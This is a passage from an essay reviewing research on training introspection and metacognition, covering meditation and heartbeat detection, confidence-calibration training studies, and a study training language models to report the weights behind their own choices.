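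The main exception is a nine-month mindfulness programme described in *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness*, in which participants became better at counting their heartbeats than a comparison group who only repeated the tests. Those whose counting improved most in the first three months also tended to gain more emotional awareness over the nine months. This fits Stichter and Fridland's idea that attending to the body helps people recognise emotions, although keener participants might simply have improved at both. According to the same review, the programme's results are not typical, because meta-analyses have found no relationship between meditation and heartbeat detection.

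Counting heartbeats is a poor test in any case. The experimenter asks a person to count the beats she feels, without taking her pulse, and usually scores her like this:

score = 1 − (difference between real and counted beats / real beats)

A woman whose heart beats 36 times in half a minute might feel none of the beats but know that her heart usually beats about 70 times a minute. If she says 35, she scores 0.97. Another woman with the same heart rate who clearly feels 20 beats and reports only those scores 0.56. A good guess can therefore score higher than a more honest report. A person could improve her score by learning her usual heart rate, or by becoming more willing to include beats she hasn't felt.

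Matching heartbeats to tones makes this kind of guessing harder, because a person can't work out when her next beat is due from her average heart rate. But she also has to judge whether a beat and a tone happen together, and she could be bad at that even if she feels her pulse distinctly.

A different objection applies to both tests. *Preliminary evidence about the effects of meditation* points out that meditators in the vipassana tradition, which includes the body scan, don't particularly practise noticing their heartbeats. Their failure is therefore evidence about whether the skill transfers to other sensations, not about whether they sense their skin more accurately. It does count against the suggestion by Fox's group that meditation may improve introspection in general, since noticing a heartbeat is about as close to the practised skill as a new test could be.

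Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues take a more favourable view in their review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* (2025). They found preliminary evidence that people with at least 1,500 hours of meditation practice are more aware of signals from inside the body. However, they warn that weaknesses in the research make lasting effects hard to identify, and that people who meditate this much may differ from the general population to begin with. They would like more studies that follow people over time.

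Ehmann and colleagues also argue that hours are a crude measure of expertise, because some people practise for years without reaching the states their traditions consider advanced. That is reasonable, but as with Morris's hypothesis, defenders could explain away any null result by saying the participants weren't advanced enough. Ehmann and colleagues accept that the field still needs clear criteria for mastery.

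### More cautious or more discerning

Meditators seldom find out whether their reports about their own minds are right. People might learn faster with such feedback, which is possible when they rate their confidence in their answers to questions. A computer can check the answers and show people how well their confidence matches their results.

Confidence ratings can look better because people have become more cautious or because they have learned to recognise their mistakes. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and says after each whether her confidence is high or low. She then takes a course that has one of these two effects and answers 100 more, again getting 70 right.

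| | Before | After the first course | After the second course |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence when right | 60 of 70 (86%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| High confidence when wrong | 24 of 30 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| The two percentages as z-scores | 1.07 and 0.84 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.84 and −0.52 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (the difference) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.37 |

A z-score converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. The conversion matters because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. The gap between 86% and 80% looks smaller than the gap between 60% and 50%, but both gaps represent almost the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals* measures sensitivity this way.

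After the first course, she expresses high confidence 57 times instead of 84. She is sure of far fewer wrong answers, but she has also lost confidence in many right ones. Her metacognitive bias has changed, while her sensitivity has hardly moved. Her high-confidence answers were right 71% of the time before the course and 74% after it, and 70% of all her answers are right, so her confidence is still of little use to someone deciding when to rely on her. It is much more useful after the second course, when her high-confidence answers are right 86% of the time and her low-confidence answers only 40%.

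### Rewarding accurate confidence

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tried to produce the second kind of change. In eight training sessions of 270 trials each, their online participants judged which of two images was brighter, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The computer adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 75% of the time, so that better confidence ratings wouldn't just reflect better brightness judgments.

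After every 27 trials, 29 people received points for how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Another 32 received points for the difficulty level they had reached, which gave them a similar incentive but no feedback on their confidence. Everyone also did one test session before the training and one after, both without points. These sessions included a memory task, in which people picked the image they had seen earlier.

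The points for confidence came from a formula. The researchers treated ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as claims that the chance of being right was 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They gave a right answer the value 1 and a wrong answer the value 0:

score = 1 − (value of the answer − claimed chance of being right)²

A rating of 4 scores 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. A rating of 3 is safer, scoring 0.89 after a right answer and 0.56 after a wrong one.

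The group that received feedback on its confidence improved on this score, while the other group got slightly worse. The improvement was about as large for memory, which nobody had practised, as for brightness. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that they had strengthened people's general ability to judge their own performance.

However, a person can raise this score without getting better at telling which of her answers are wrong. Someone who is right 75% of the time averages 0.64 if she gives every answer a rating of 2, and 0.81 if she gives every answer a 3. The trained group became much more confident, which could explain part of its improvement.

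Carpenter's group therefore measured bias and sensitivity separately, adjusting sensitivity for how well people had done the task. The adjusted sensitivity also rose in the trained group, and simulations showed that raising everyone's confidence alone would have lowered it. But when the researchers analyzed each measure separately, they couldn't tell whether either improvement had carried over to memory, so their evidence for a general skill comes from the score that combines both.

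Some of the skill is plausibly general. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* reports that people who are good at judging their accuracy in one kind of task tend to be good at it in others, although part of the ability is specific to each kind. Even so, training people on one task won't necessarily help them judge their accuracy in others.

### Why the improvement may not be real

In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed Carpenter's data and found that most of the gain appeared suddenly, at the first training session. After that, the trained group did not improve significantly more than the control group. Because people usually need time to learn a skill, the researchers looked for something else that had changed between the test session and the training.

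The researchers found two changes between the first session and training. First, training offered points, and the prospect of a reward can itself raise confidence. Second, the meaning of the scale shifted. In the first session, a participant would naturally use a rating of 1 for a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right when there are two options. In training, the instructions and points led the confidence group to treat a 1 as certainty that the answer was wrong. People are rarely certain of that, so they had little use for the lower ratings and mostly chose between 3 and 4.

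This could make people look more discerning than before. A person who uses two ratings instead of four has only one boundary between ratings to keep steady over hundreds of trials, instead of three. If the boundaries she uses shift less, her confidence will follow her accuracy more closely, even if she is no better at sensing when she is wrong. Carpenter's group simulated a general rise in confidence, not a more consistent use of the scale, so their simulations don't rule this out.

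Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with points in every session and a scale whose meaning stayed the same. They found moderate evidence that it did not improve sensitivity. This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't settle the question. Their registered plan was to test up to 100 people and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough in either direction, and they stopped at the first check, with 18 people. They also used Carpenter's control group instead of training their own, and that group had done the first and last sessions without points.

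Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested a simpler kind of feedback in a much larger study, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*. People judged whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os and rated their confidence, and about half then saw the word "correct" or "wrong". One experiment had 443 participants and lasted a day, and the other had 75 participants, who did 500 trials a day for a week.

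Haddara and Rahnev found that feedback had no effect on metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's mistakes, even after seven days, but it reduced bias. They measured bias across the whole group by checking whether people who were better at the task were also more confident on average. With feedback, confidence and performance matched more closely. A participant who kept seeing "wrong" could conclude that she was worse at the task than she had thought and lower her ratings generally, without getting any better at spotting which answers were mistakes.

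This does not directly contradict Carpenter's result, because Haddara and Rahnev gave feedback only on people's answers, and feedback on confidence could still work. A person who rates her confidence 4 and then sees "wrong" does learn that her confidence was misplaced, but she earns nothing for correcting it.

People can become less biased in judging their own performance without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants underestimated their performance by 14.5 points on average before doing a task and by 6.3 afterwards. The improvement was significant both with and without feedback, although its size differed between the two groups, so feedback does not explain the whole change.

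### Extending the training to motives

Even if the training works as Carpenter and colleagues claim, it may not help people know their motives. In a confidence rating, people judge their answer to a question about something outside themselves, such as which image is brighter. To rate it well, they need signs that they might be wrong, such as having hesitated or having found the images hard to tell apart, but they don't need to know how they reached the answer. The woman who turned down the job could judge very well whether she had picked the brighter image and still be wrong about why she refused the job.

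Feedback also requires a known correct answer. The computer has a record of which image was brighter, but nobody can tell the woman after each decision whether the commute or the interviewer influenced her. A coach or therapist could give her an opinion, and with enough practice her explanations might come to agree with it, but they would be more accurate only if the opinion was right.

Learning to judge one's own motives is also harder for other reasons. Carpenter's participants made 2,160 similar judgements in a few weeks, while people choose jobs only a few times in their lives. The participants also had no reason to care which image was brighter, whereas someone who examines her motives may prefer one answer to another. Even the guided interviews about swapped photographs don't seem to have taught a general skill.

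Decision weights are more promising, because a person's reports could be checked against the weights fitted to their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach with two language models, GPT-4o and a smaller version. They trained the models on the choices of 100 characters with randomly generated weights, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, without stating the weights. The models' reports of the weights then correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those fitted to their choices. Training on accurate reports for some characters raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for other characters. It also raised them from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70 for new kinds of choices, where the researchers had not instilled any weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel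 (2026) argue that the evidence for introspection in language models is insufficient, and note that these reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a choice as it happens. The experiment is also not evidence about people, because the researchers trained the models by adjusting their internal connections, and people don't learn that way.

Researchers could still run a human version of the experiment. People would make a hundred choices between homes, report how much weight they gave each feature, and then see the weights estimated from their choices. After several rounds with different kinds of options, they would choose between films and report their weights without feedback. If they described these choices more accurately than people who had practised without feedback, the training would have carried over to a new kind of choice.

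Participants might still have learned a rule about themselves instead of learning to observe themselves. A participant who saw that she always listed six features but used two could start naming only two, and her reports would improve even if she noticed no more than before. The last step of Morris's three-step test would therefore matter here too, with an observer who had seen the same feedback and could apply the same rule to her choices.
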